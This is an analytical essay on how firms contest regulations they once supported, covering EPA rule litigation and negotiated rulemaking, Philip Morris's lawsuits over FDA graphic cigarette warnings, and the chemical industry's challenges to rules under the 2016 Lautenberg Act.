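Significant rules were more likely to be challenged in court. Coglianese examined 220 significant rules issued under the main air pollution and hazardous waste statutes from 1980 to 1991, and found suits against 77 of them, or 35%. The rate was 31% for air pollution and 43% for hazardous waste.

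These figures include suits by environmental groups, so they overstate how often industry sued. Wagner and colleagues found petitions or lawsuits against about a fifth of the 90 air pollution rules. Of the 20 challenges they could classify, industry alone filed nine, public interest groups alone filed four, and both filed in the other seven. The EPA's records probably omit some challenges.

The low rates of litigation are consistent with firms gaining from delay. Many rules cost too little to justify a lawsuit, and the EPA can prevent other suits by changing a rule before it becomes final. Firms may also sue without wanting a judgment. Nearly half of the petitions against the EPA in the main appeals court for such cases between 1979 and 1990 ended in voluntary dismissal before any oral hearing. Looking only at court decisions therefore misses most of the effort that firms put into contesting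 rules.

### Rules that firms helped to write

Some firms may sue because an agency misunderstood their business and wrote a bad rule. If that were the main cause, firms should rarely challenge rules they helped write. One test is negotiated rulemaking, in which a committee of firms, trade associations, citizen groups and agency staff tries to agree on a text before the public comment period. Congress endorsed the method in 1990, largely to speed up rulemaking and reduce lawsuits.

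The committee's agreement has little legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) explains that the agency may decide not to propose the agreed text, and that groups on the committee may oppose the rule they helped to write.

The National Performance Review, a reform programme of the Clinton administration, reported that negotiation had cut the rate of lawsuits against EPA rules from 80% to 20%. The 80% came from Ruckelshaus's speeches and the 20% from an incomplete check of ten rules. Coglianese searched the court records for all 12 negotiated rules that the EPA had completed and found challenges to at least six.

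| EPA rules | Number of rules | Challenges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, 1987–1991 | 1,568 | 411 | 26% |
| Significant air and hazardous waste rules, 1980–1991 | 220 | 77 | 35% |
| Negotiated rules completed by 1996 | 12 | 6 | 50% |

With only 12 negotiated rules, chance could explain the gap between 50% and 35%. If the true risk of a challenge were 35%, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. If it were 20%, as the National Performance Review reported, this would happen only about one time in fifty. The figures are good evidence that negotiation doesn't greatly reduce lawsuits, but they don't show that it causes them.

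Negotiation did not save much time either. An earlier study found that four negotiated rules took 778 days on average, compared with 1,108 for EPA rules in general. Coglianese's average for all 12 negotiated rules was 1,013 days. It rose to 1,129 when he added three unfinished rules and assumed the EPA would issue them at the end of 1996.

Philip Harter, a lawyer who had promoted negotiated rulemaking since the early 1980s, called these findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". By Coglianese's account, Harter objected that official notices were a poor way to measure time, because an agency may publish its first notice long before negotiations begin. Coglianese replied that he had counted only from when the agency announced its plan to negotiate. Harter also pointed out that new legislation had delayed one of the rules for reasons unrelated to the negotiation. Coglianese agreed, but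 noted that such delays affect ordinary rules too.

Harter told Congress that nobody had ever sued over a negotiated rule that the agency had issued "intact". On this view, a suit filed after the agency has altered the agreed text does not count as a failure of negotiation. Coglianese answered that outsiders had sued over rules that the negotiators accepted. One example, though not formally a negotiated rulemaking, was a 1991 agreement to reduce haze over the Grand Canyon. Environmental groups and the owners of the power plant involved accepted it, but five irrigation districts that bought electricity from the plant sued because they expected to pay more.

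Harter's defence has some force, since people who took no part in a negotiation never agreed to its outcome. Harter had also predicted in 1982 that some parties would still sue, and had said the main benefit of negotiation was that it lets people concentrate on their real interests. The Congressional Research Service describes a study in which participants in negotiations were more satisfied with the information the process produced than people who had commented on ordinary rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, maintained that Harter's criticisms lacked support and that negotiated rulemaking had not delivered what its advocates promised. Researchers still disagreed in 2006 about whether the number of lawsuits was the right measure of success.

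The EPA's 1994 rule on cleaner petrol is the hardest case for the defenders. The committee included environmentalists and representatives of the car, oil and renewable fuel industries. One news report called the result a "nearly litigation-proof agreement". Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association with a seat on the committee, filed suit, and so did Texaco.

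The oil industry's suits concerned particular provisions. The institute and Texaco objected that the EPA would publish each refiner's baseline, the figure against which it measured that refiner's fuel. Fina objected to its own baseline, and Amerada Hess to an inconsistency between two sets of fuel limits. The EPA agreed to keep some of the baseline information confidential and adjusted Fina's figure. It also acknowledged the error that Amerada Hess had found, which was a drafting mistake the negotiations had failed to prevent.

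A trade association of tank truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, also sued, over its members' liability for fuel that failed to meet the standards. The EPA agreed to revise that part of the rule as well.

The American Petroleum Institute later asked the EPA to reconsider the second phase of limits on nitrogen oxides, arguing that these limits broke the negotiated agreement. The EPA rejected the request, replying that the committee had settled only the first phase.

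## Why did Philip Morris sue over a tobacco law it had championed?

In the late 1990s, Philip Morris fought the FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes in court. It then spent most of the next decade asking Congress to give the FDA that authority. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 did so, but it also required large graphic health warnings, which the company had earlier tried to keep out of any bill. Philip Morris USA has since sued twice over the FDA rule that would introduce these warnings, and American cigarette packs still carry warnings that date from 1984.

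The parent company, Philip Morris, changed its name to Altria in the early 2000s. Its subsidiary Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro and other cigarettes for the American market, brought the later lawsuits described here. Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes in other countries, took no part in them. It had separated from Altria in 2008, according to a *News analysis* report on its first stockholders' meeting.

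### From opponent to supporter

In August 1996, the FDA claimed the power to regulate nicotine as a drug and tobacco products as medical devices. Its rules restricted advertising that children would see and required packs to carry the label "Nicotine-Delivery Device for Persons 18 or Over". Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, arguing that Congress had never given the agency this power. The Supreme Court agreed in March 2000.

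Philip Morris had begun to reconsider its position on regulation before it won the lawsuit. In 1997, the major tobacco companies reached a settlement with state attorneys general that would have given the FDA limited authority, but Congress did not approve it. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, date the company's internal discussions of a new policy to October 1998, while the lawsuit was still under way. They drew on about 3,000 relevant company documents made public under a 1998 settlement with 46 states.

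Soon after the Supreme Court's ruling, Philip Morris began to publicise its support for regulation. It wanted the FDA to regulate cigarettes as cigarettes, not as medical devices, and asked for rules that were "tough" but "reasonable".

### The company's reasons, in public and in private

In June 2000, Philip Morris said publicly that the industry would benefit from "the increased predictability that comes with knowing what the rules are". Before giving more detail, it commissioned 12 focus groups to learn which explanations people would believe. Participants found business benefits more plausible than moral motives, and a national poll in March 2001 confirmed this. In an internal memo, the company then chose stability, predictability, uniformity and informed adult choice as its core messages. It may well have wanted predictability, but its public explanation is weak evidence of its motives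 because it chose that explanation partly for its believability.

Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, gave the board of directors a different emphasis in March 2001, presenting regulation as part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again and end its isolation. The company's polling suggested that this could work, because the share of people with an unfavourable view of it fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. Its research also found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005).

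Philip Morris also thought some regulation was inevitable, and said so publicly and privately. It expected better terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. This is strategic accommodation, but the company went further than most firms that accommodate a law, since its lawyers drafted model legislation and it gave members of Congress language for their bills.

Philip Morris also had lawsuits by smokers to consider. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) discuss a 1998 legal paper in which the company described the regulation it could accept. Under that regulation, adults would continue to assume the inherent risks of smoking, and the government would become responsible for keeping them informed. Glantz and colleagues read this as a plan to shift liability away from the company.

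The company's support had conditions. In early 2000, staff of Senator Bill Frist were drafting an FDA bill that would have repealed a 1965 preemption clause. The clause stopped states from requiring their own warnings on packs, and courts had read it as blocking some damage claims against the industry. John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told colleagues he had made clear to the staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill that repealed the clause.

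Philip Morris also opposed graphic warnings. In an internal list of priorities, the company wanted text-only warnings fixed at 25% of the pack. Canada had recently introduced warnings with pictures of smoking-related disease, which had proved effective in encouraging smokers to quit. In a draft press statement, Philip Morris objected that such warnings "humiliate adults for legal choices they make".

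McDaniel and Malone also found that the company hid how closely it was involved. Parrish told the *Washington Post* in June 2001 that Philip Morris had "significant problems" with a House bill by Representative Tom Davis and did not back it. Yet the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, an op-ed and a letter to colleagues for Davis to use to promote the bill.

These documents, most of which the company wrote around 2001, are good evidence of what its executives wanted then. The researchers found only 115 from 2003 and none from 2004, so the documents cannot show what Altria's managers expected when they endorsed the final law in 2009.

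### What the company accepted in 2009

The Senate supported an FDA bill in 2004 but the House did not, and the bill's sponsors tried again in 2005. Glantz and colleagues describe the version that passed in June 2009 as a compromise between Philip Morris and tobacco control organisations, which believed they could not win without the company. It gave Philip Morris only some of the terms it had sought.

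| Subject | Philip Morris's position around 2001 | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | 25% of the pack | Top half of the front and back |
| Form of the warnings | Text only | Text with colour graphics |
| Warnings in advertisements | 20% of the area | At least 20% of the area |
| Nicotine | The FDA should not be able to eliminate it | The FDA may not require a reduction to zero |
| State powers | Keep the 1965 preemption clause | States may regulate marketing but not product standards or labelling |

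The Act also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright, and it exempted products on the market by February 15, 2007 from the approval that new ones would need. Philip Morris's main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill. They had a commercial reason, because Philip Morris led the market and restrictions on advertising and new products make a leader harder to displace. Glantz and colleagues thought even a perfect law would help Philip Morris for this reason, so raising rivals' costs was plausibly part of its motive.

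The law clearly required graphic warnings. Congress wrote nine warnings, such as "Smoking can kill you", and gave the FDA 24 months to issue rules requiring colour graphics to go with them. It also let the agency "adjust" the format, graphics and text if this would improve public understanding of the risks.

In a letter endorsing the Act, Altria's chief executive, Michael Szymanczyk, wrote that the company had "repeatedly expressed First Amendment reservations about certain provisions". He singled out provisions that could restrict what a manufacturer truthfully says about its products. He had therefore warned of a possible dispute over free speech, but his example concerned limits on the company's own statements, not pictures the government would make it print.

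The Act required the FDA to consider matters such as "technical achievability" and the risk of a black market when setting product standards. Glantz and colleagues predicted that these requirements would provide "fertile ground for years of lawsuits".

### Lawsuits by the company's rivals

Philip Morris USA took part in three of the six main disputes over warnings and labels.

| Dispute | Did Philip Morris USA sue? | Result by December 2026 |
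|---|---|---|
| The Act itself, from 2009 | No | Court upheld nearly all of the challenged provisions |
| First graphic warning rule, 2011 | No | Court cancelled the graphics |
| Guidance on label changes, 2015 | Yes | Split decision |
| Second warning rule, Texas, 2020 | No | Free-speech claim failed, but the rule is on hold |
| Second warning rule, Washington, D.C., 2020 | Yes | Companies dropped the suit |
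| Second warning rule, Georgia, 2024 | Yes | Court cancelled the rule, and the FDA appealed |

The company's rivals challenged the statute first, contesting its requirement for graphic warnings and several restrictions on marketing. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Federal Court Cases*, a summary by an advocacy group that filed briefs supporting the FDA, reports that a federal appeals court upheld all the challenged provisions in 2012 except a ban on colour and imagery in most tobacco advertising.

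In 2011, the FDA issued its first warning rule, which paired an image with each of the nine warnings Congress had written. Five tobacco companies sued, but Philip Morris USA again did not join them. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the graphics in 2012 on free-speech grounds, because the FDA had not shown that they would directly reduce smoking.

Philip Morris USA did not challenge the nine-warning rule, which followed the statute closely. This is some evidence that the company accepted the rule, but it had little to gain from suing. When a court cancels a rule, every company benefits, so Philip Morris USA gained from its rivals' victory without paying legal fees or damaging its reputation.

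### The 2015 dispute over label changes

Philip Morris USA's first suit over the Act was about the FDA's review of new products, not health warnings. In March 2015, the FDA issued guidance on when a changed product counts as a new one that it must review before sale. The agency thought a new label could be enough if it made the product distinct, even if the cigarettes were identical. A change in the number of cigarettes in a pack could also require a review.

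Philip Morris USA, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard asked a federal court to declare the guidance unlawful and stop the FDA from enforcing it. They withdrew the suit when the agency agreed to reconsider. The revised guidance kept the main points, so Philip Morris USA and Reynolds sued again. In August 2016, the court ruled for the companies on label changes and for the FDA on quantity changes.

The law that Altria had endorsed clearly required review of new products, but it gave much less support for reviewing label changes. The Act's definition of a modified product mentions design, components, ingredients and nicotine, but not labels. Elsewhere it lets the FDA require prior approval of statements on labels, but only by issuing a regulation, and guidance is not a regulation. On labels, then, the company was asking the FDA to follow the law as written. Its objection about quantities was weaker,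 because the court thought the FDA had read that part of the Act correctly.

### The second warning rule

After its defeat in 2012, the FDA took years to write another warning rule. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups sued over the delay, and in 2018 a judge found that the agency had unlawfully withheld the rule. The FDA published the final rule in March 2020.

The new rule had eleven warnings, two more than Congress had written. The FDA now justified them by arguing that they would improve public understanding. Its earlier justification, that warnings would reduce smoking, had failed in court.

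Philip Morris USA and another manufacturer sued in Washington, D.C., to strike down the warning rule, while R.J. Reynolds led a separate suit in Texas. According to *Philip Morris USA v. FDA*, a page by Public Citizen, a consumer group that supported the warnings in court, the Washington plaintiffs argued among other things that the warnings violated their freedom of speech. They dropped their case in March 2023 without a ruling because the Texas court had already cancelled the rule on free-speech grounds.

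In 2024, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, unanimously reversed the Texas ruling in the companies' favor. They held that the warnings were "factual and uncontroversial" and did not violate the First Amendment. The full Fifth Circuit and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the case went back to the Texas court for the companies' other claims.

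Philip Morris USA was not a party in Texas, so the ruling did not prevent it from making the free-speech argument elsewhere. In December 2024, it sued in Georgia, which is in a different appeals circuit. Retailers and distributors joined the suit, including a Georgia association of convenience stores. Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* reports that they called the rule a "sea change" for the industry and accused the FDA of exceeding its authority. They asked the court to cancel the whole rule.

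### What the Georgia court decided

Judge Lisa Godbey Wood of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia cancelled the rule on August 29, 2025. Her opinion in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025) rejects most of the Philip Morris arguments it considers and leaves the First Amendment claim undecided.

Philip Morris USA argued that the Act allowed exactly nine warnings, and that the power to "adjust" their text covered only slight changes. Wood disagreed, because another section of the law mentions "additional or different statements" that the FDA may require by regulation. During the comment period, the company had instead asked the FDA to reduce its 13 proposed warnings to 12 or 9, mainly because 13 would be very hard to print and distribute equally. The FDA said the company had therefore given up the right to argue that only nine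 were lawful. Wood thought this might be true under the rule that courts in Washington follow, but declined to apply that rule in Georgia.

The company also lost on the science. The FDA had tested 15 new statements against the nine in the Act and kept the ten that did better on whether people found the information new and whether they said they had learned something. It then compared those ten, and five from the Act, with the warnings already on packs. Thirteen did better, and eleven reached the final rule. Philip Morris USA objected that finding something new is not the same as understanding it. Wood accepted the FDA's explanation that these measures capture an early step towards understanding.

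The FDA lost because it had not published the raw data from its studies, only hundreds of pages of reports on them. Philip Morris USA obtained the data during the lawsuit and found that one of the old warnings, "Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide", scored significantly higher for new information than four of the FDA's revised warnings. The agency had hidden this result by comparing its warnings with the average for the four old ones. Had the FDA published the data, the company could have raised the result in its comments.

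This was a real fault, since outsiders could not check the averages the agency relied on. But the ruling is narrower than the outcome suggests. Wood acknowledged that the company's comments might not have changed the FDA's decision. She also found a persuasive argument that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to release such data, but she was bound by a contrary precedent from her own appeals court.

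The FDA asked to keep the rule in place while it corrected the error. Wood cancelled the rule instead, noting that a Texas order had already suspended it and that neither side had shown that cancelling it would cause much disruption.

### Appeals in 2026

The FDA appealed on October 27, 2025, as Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit* (2025) reports. In its brief, the agency argued that the missing data did not justify cancelling the rule, according to Mealey's *Government Says Vacatur Of Tobacco Graphic Warnings Rule Was Improper* (2026). In April 2026, Philip Morris USA asked the Eleventh Circuit to uphold Wood's decision.

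R.J. Reynolds and other tobacco businesses then told the court that Philip Morris must not be the only company free to ignore the rule, because consumers might assume that its cigarettes were safer, Law360's *Philip Morris USA Inc., et al v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* reports. It would be alone in this only if the appeals court limited the ruling to the companies that sued. Philip Morris USA had asked Wood to cancel the rule for everyone, so this suit does not look like an attempt to burden its rivals. As of early December 2026, there was no reported decision in the appeal, and the FDA had not announced a replacement rule.

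Meanwhile, the Texas case turned in the industry's favour. In January 2025, the judge postponed the rule for every company it covers, not just those that had sued, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigarette Makers Win Halt to Enforcement of FDA Labeling Rule* (2025) reports. The Fifth Circuit upheld that order on August 18, 2026. The court found that the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by requiring eleven warnings when Congress had prescribed nine, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Delay of FDA's Graphic Cigarette Warning Rule*, an announcement by a law firm that represents one of the companies.

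The court that had found the warnings constitutional in 2024 now found that there were probably too many of them. The Georgia court had accepted the number but cancelled the rule for another reason. Even if the FDA wins its appeal in the Georgia case, the Texas order still suspends the rule. If the FDA loses, a new rule could take years, and the old warnings will stay until 15 months after it is issued, according to JD Supra's copy of the Tobacco Law Blog article.

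### Did Philip Morris go back on its support?

Altria publicly endorsed the Act, and its subsidiary then tried to cancel a duty under it, so the case meets the strict definition of backing a law and fighting its application. It is harder to judge whether the company acted in bad faith, because its arguments relate to what it had endorsed in very different ways.

The free-speech argument is the hardest to reconcile with the endorsement. Congress required colour graphics depicting the harms of smoking, and almost any such picture would be unpleasant. Philip Morris USA had opposed graphic warnings of any kind since about 2001. It could say that it objected only to the FDA's choice of images, and that Altria had mentioned First Amendment concerns in 2009, but it seems more likely that it accepted the warnings to get the law passed and hoped to avoid them later.

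The company has a better case on the number of warnings. Two courts have read the same statute in opposite ways, so a reasonable person could think nine was the limit. The request for "12 or 9" suggests that the number was not the company's main concern in 2019, when it was worried about printing. The legal argument became more attractive in 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended the *Chevron* doctrine.

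Robert Califf, who headed the FDA when Philip Morris USA sued in Georgia, calls the choice between nine and eleven warnings trivial compared with the lives that warnings could save (*Smoke and Mirrors*, 2026). He may be right, but if two extra warnings mattered so little, the FDA could have used Congress's nine and avoided this legal risk. Using nine might not have protected the rule, though, since other companies defeated the 2011 rule, which also had nine.

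The complaint about missing data is the weakest evidence of the company's intentions, because a manufacturer could have made it whether it supported or opposed graphic warnings. But a supporter would probably have been satisfied with publication of the data and a new comment period, while Philip Morris USA asked the court to cancel the rule.

The company also had a financial reason to prefer delay, whatever it thought of the rule. Califf reports an FDA estimate that compliance would cost about $1.2 billion over ten years at a discount rate of 7%, or $1.6 billion at 3%. Postponing those costs by one year would save roughly $80 million at 7% and $50 million at 3%. These figures cover the whole industry and include some government costs, but exclude any sales that the warnings would prevent.

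Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, published in September 2026, describes a newer challenge by vape and nicotine pouch subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds. The subsidiaries say the FDA takes years longer than the statute allows to review their new products, while illegal Chinese products flood the market. If the claim about the deadline is correct, they are asking the FDA to do what the 2009 Act already requires. They also have a commercial motive, because each year of delay leaves more of the market to competitors that ignore the law.

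## What has the US chemical industry contested since backing the 2016 chemicals law?

The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the main trade association of US chemical makers, supported the Lautenberg Act of 2016, which strengthened the EPA's power to restrict dangerous chemicals. In 2024, ACC asked a court to cancel one of the first major restrictions the EPA issued under the Act, and the court did so in September 2026. Earlier, in 2017, ACC had gone to court on the EPA's side, defending its rules against a challenge by environmental groups.

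### Why ACC wanted a new law

The Lautenberg Act rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA). *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020) traces the original law to a 1971 report in which White House advisers urged the government to consider people's total exposure to a chemical and to act before harm occurred.

The 1976 law was weak in practice because it made the EPA weigh a chemical's risks against the cost of restricting it. In 1991, a federal appeals court overturned an asbestos rule that the EPA had spent ten years preparing. The judges found that the agency had not considered less burdensome alternatives to a ban or properly compared costs and benefits. Afterward, the EPA gave low priority to using its power to restrict existing chemicals, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026).

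Chemical makers had reasons to dislike a weak federal law. They joined the negotiations because the public had lost confidence in the safety of their products, according to *This speaks volumes*, by Richard Denison. Denison was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group that also supported the 2016 Act. States had meanwhile begun to restrict chemicals themselves. When President Obama signed the Act, he credited the American Chemistry Council (ACC) and the consumer goods company S.C. Johnson with pushing hard for it, and said it would give companies certainty.

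The Act also gave the industry partial preemption of state law. Once the EPA finds that a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, or issues a final rule restricting it, states generally cannot add restrictions on the uses the agency evaluated. States kept the restrictions they had adopted before April 22, 2016. Companies also won the right to ask the EPA to evaluate a chemical. Denison wrote in *ACC's state of denial about the Lautenberg Act widens* that they wanted this right mainly to get a federal review of chemicals that states or customers were already acting against.

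In return, Congress required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals and barred it from considering costs when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. The House passed the Act 403 to 12, and the Senate passed it by voice vote.

### One solvent with five uses

Much of the later dispute concerns a few phrases in the law. The EPA must determine "whether a chemical substance presents an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment "under the conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, process, use and dispose of the chemical. If the EPA finds such a risk, it must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" so that the chemical "no longer presents such ...".

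The first phrase could mean that the EPA should judge the chemical as a whole or judge each use separately. It is also unclear whether the agency may assume that workers wear protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators.

A hypothetical solvent shows why these choices matter. Suppose the EPA considers a daily dose above 10 units an unreasonable risk, and protective equipment blocks 90% of a worker's dose. People who use the solvent at home wear none.

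| Use | Daily dose without equipment | Daily dose if workers wear equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Degreasing metal parts | 200 | 20 |
| Stripping paint on building sites | 60 | 6 |
| Testing samples in a laboratory | 8 | 0.8 |
| Making another chemical in closed tanks | 3 | 0.3 |
| Gluing things at home | 30 | 30 |

The EPA could combine the two choices in four ways:

| Method | No equipment assumed | Equipment assumed |
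|---|---|---|
| Separate verdict on each use | Unreasonable risk in three uses | Unreasonable risk in two uses |
| One verdict on the whole solvent | Unreasonable risk, so all five uses are open to restriction | Probably the same, though only two uses exceed the limit |

The EPA's verdict on paint stripping depends on whether it assumes that workers wear protective equipment. If it does, the dose is 6 units and the agency finds no unreasonable risk. It then has no power under TSCA to require the equipment, although the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, might. If the EPA doesn't make the assumption, it finds an unreasonable risk and can require the equipment.

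Labour groups want the EPA to consider protective equipment only when it chooses a remedy, because they regard it as a "nonrisk factor", which the Act forbids the agency to consider when judging a risk. Industry groups, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in its *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief East Fork Enterprises Inc. v. EPA*, reply that ignoring safety practices exaggerates the danger. Both sides have a point, since the real dose depends on how many workers wear the equipment and how well it fits.

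Laboratory testing and closed-tank production are below the limit in both columns, so they escape restriction if the EPA judges each use separately. Its findings would generally also stop states from restricting those uses. If the EPA judges the solvent as a whole, it can restrict these two uses because others are dangerous, which industry groups call arbitrary. Even then, the law allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary", which limits what the agency can impose on a low-risk use.

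The case for judging a chemical as a whole, rather than use by use, is strongest when people are exposed in more than one way. A technician who tests samples and also works near the tanks receives 11 units a day, which is above the limit even though the dose from each use is below it. The EPA could count combined doses under either method, but it is more likely to miss them if it studies each use separately.

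The sides also disagree about when the EPA may ban a use of a chemical. In a lawsuit over asbestos, industry groups pointed out that the EPA had set a workplace exposure limit to apply until a ban took effect. They argued that the law does not allow the ban if a company can meet that limit. On this view, the EPA could not ban paint stripping with the invented solvent if contractors could keep doses below 10 units.

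### How the EPA changed its method

The EPA had to write a framework rule setting the procedure for all its evaluations of existing chemicals. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, it proposed a rule under which it would evaluate all of a chemical's uses. The Trump administration published a quite different final rule in July.

Denison blames Nancy Beck, a senior ACC official until she joined the EPA at the end of April. He says she heavily rewrote the proposal, and that the result matched in many respects what the industry had requested in its comments, some of which she had co-authored. EDF was suing the EPA over the rules when Denison wrote this, so his is an opponent's account. The final rule also let a company request an evaluation that covered only the uses it chose.

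In September 2017, ACC and 16 other industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, asked to join the lawsuits on the EPA's side. Denison took this as proof that the rules favoured industry. Bill Blake, a reader commenting below the article, objected that the request showed only that the industry did not want its burden to increase. That seems right, since companies might defend even a demanding rule if they expected its replacement to be worse.

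In 2019 the court found that it had no basis for ruling on whether the EPA should judge the whole chemical, because the 2017 rule was ambiguous enough to let the agency do so or not.

In June 2020, the EPA published its first evaluation under the new law, on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. *Illegal, unscientific, and un-health protective* (Denison, 2020) describes the solvent as carcinogenic and acutely lethal. The agency judged each of 53 uses separately and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 and none in the other six (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review*). According to Earthjustice's *Trump's EPA Sued Over Understating Risks of Deadly Chemical*, community, labour and environmental groups sued because the EPA had cleared manufacturing, disposal and several other uses.

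Under President Biden, the EPA reversed both choices. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that in 2021 the agency stopped assuming that workers always wear protective equipment. In April 2024, the EPA wrote this change into a new framework rule, which also required it to evaluate every use of each chemical and reach a single verdict on that chemical. The EPA explained that assuming workers wear equipment could lead it to underestimate the risk to them.

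The American Chemistry Council (2024) called the rule "concerning" and said it departed unnecessarily from the "risk-based approaches Congress authorized" in 2016. It predicted delay and confusion and asked the EPA to reconsider.

In September 2025, the second Trump administration's EPA proposed to return to separate verdicts and to let itself consider protective equipment again. Under the proposal, it could also leave some uses and sources of exposure out of an evaluation, so that it could concentrate on the most dangerous ones and meet its deadlines. For the invented solvent, the EPA might never examine the laboratory or the closed tanks, and so would not discover the technician's combined dose.

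ACC criticised the 2024 rule again in its comments on the proposal. The attorneys general of 15 states opposed the change, as did labour and environmental groups. MAHA Action, a group from the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, which is usually friendlier to the administration, also opposed it. The EPA planned to finalise the change in April 2026 but later moved the date to July.

### Who sued, and what they won

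ACC publicly criticised the 2024 framework rule, but it is less clear whether any industry group sued over it. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) lists only one case against the rule, which is named after the United Steelworkers union and which the court has put on hold. The case name includes only the first challenger, so industry groups may have joined too.

The record is much clearer for the EPA's rules on single chemicals.

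| EPA rule | Industry challengers | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Methylene chloride in consumer paint removers, 2019 | Halogenated Solvents Industry Alliance | Court rejected the challenge in 2021 |
| Methylene chloride in nearly all other uses, 2024 | ACC, East Fork Enterprises, Epic Paint | Court cancelled the rule in September 2026 |
| Chrysotile asbestos, 2024 | Texas Chemistry Council and others | Court heard the case in June 2026 |
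| Trichloroethylene, 2024 | ACC and others | Sides were filing briefs in August 2026 |
| Perchloroethylene, 2024 | FabriClean Supply and others | On hold while the EPA revises the rule |
| Carbon tetrachloride, 2024 | Olin Corporation and others | On hold while the EPA revises the rule |

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) supported the 2016 Act and then sued to cancel duties under it, so it meets the strict definition of backing a law and then fighting its application.

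Industry has lost at least one case, *Labor Council v. EPA*, in which a federal appeals court rejected all the challenges to the 2019 ban on consumer paint removers. The challengers included a solvent makers' association, as well as health and environmental groups that wanted the EPA to restrict commercial uses too.

The EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride was much broader. It banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls, so it restricted even the six uses that the agency had cleared in 2020. For the uses it still allowed, the EPA limited the average concentration in the air over eight hours to 2 parts per million, compared with OSHA's limit of 25. It also set a 15-minute limit of 16 parts per million, compared with OSHA's limit of 125 for a similar period.

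ACC joined two smaller companies in challenging the rule, as the party list in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA* (2024) shows. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued for stricter regulation. In December 2024, the EPA defended its methods in a brief. Five months later, under the new administration, it told the court it would no longer defend two of its positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025). The agency planned to reconsider both its single risk finding for the whole chemical and its treatment of protective equipment.

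On September 15, 2026, three judges of the Fifth Circuit unanimously cancelled the EPA's methylene chloride rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. They held that the EPA must evaluate each use (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). They also found that the agency lacked substantial evidence for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment and had not shown that such broad bans and low limits were necessary. They rejected the Sierra Club's challenge.

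TSCA requires the EPA to support its rules with "substantial evidence", a more demanding test than agencies usually face (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). Industry groups therefore have a better chance of overturning a chemical rule than an ordinary regulation.

The decision supports ACC's claim that its reading of the Act was reasonable, but the support is weaker because the EPA was no longer defending its methods when the judges heard the case. In 2020, the EPA had judged each use separately, as ACC wanted, and still found an unreasonable risk in 47 of them. The court cancelled the restrictions on those uses too, so companies do not have to follow any of the 2024 restrictions until the EPA writes a new rule.

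Other courts may disagree. In the trichloroethylene case, which is before a different appeals court, a group of states argues that the EPA was right to act on the solvent's risk "as a whole" (California Attorney General, *TCE amicus brief*, 2026). Two unions had challenged the trichloroethylene rule as too weak, but in March 2026 they asked to drop their challenge and stay in the case to oppose industry (Borst, *Labor unions U-turn on chemical solvent case*, 2026).

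Courts have also found the EPA too lenient. In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the Yurok Tribe in a case about a toxic flame retardant. The court found that the EPA had not produced enough evidence to justify leaving several sources of exposure unregulated.

Chemical companies have gained time without winning in court. The EPA has asked judges to pause several cases while it rewrites the rules. In July 2026, the agency delayed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals (Borst, 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*).

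### Did ACC abandon the 2016 bargain?

Denison, of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), wrote in September 2017 that the industry had professed support for "balance and compromise" a little over a year earlier, but had turned to "short-term, opportunistic thinking" once the political climate changed.

Cal Dooley, chief executive of the American Chemistry Council (ACC), rejected the charge in March 2018, saying ACC was "not deviating in any way" from what it had committed to do. He accused EDF of reinterpreting parts of the law. ACC has kept to this position, maintaining in *The Foundation Is Set* (2026) that the 2016 Act made necessary changes but that "implementation hasn't lived up to the promise".

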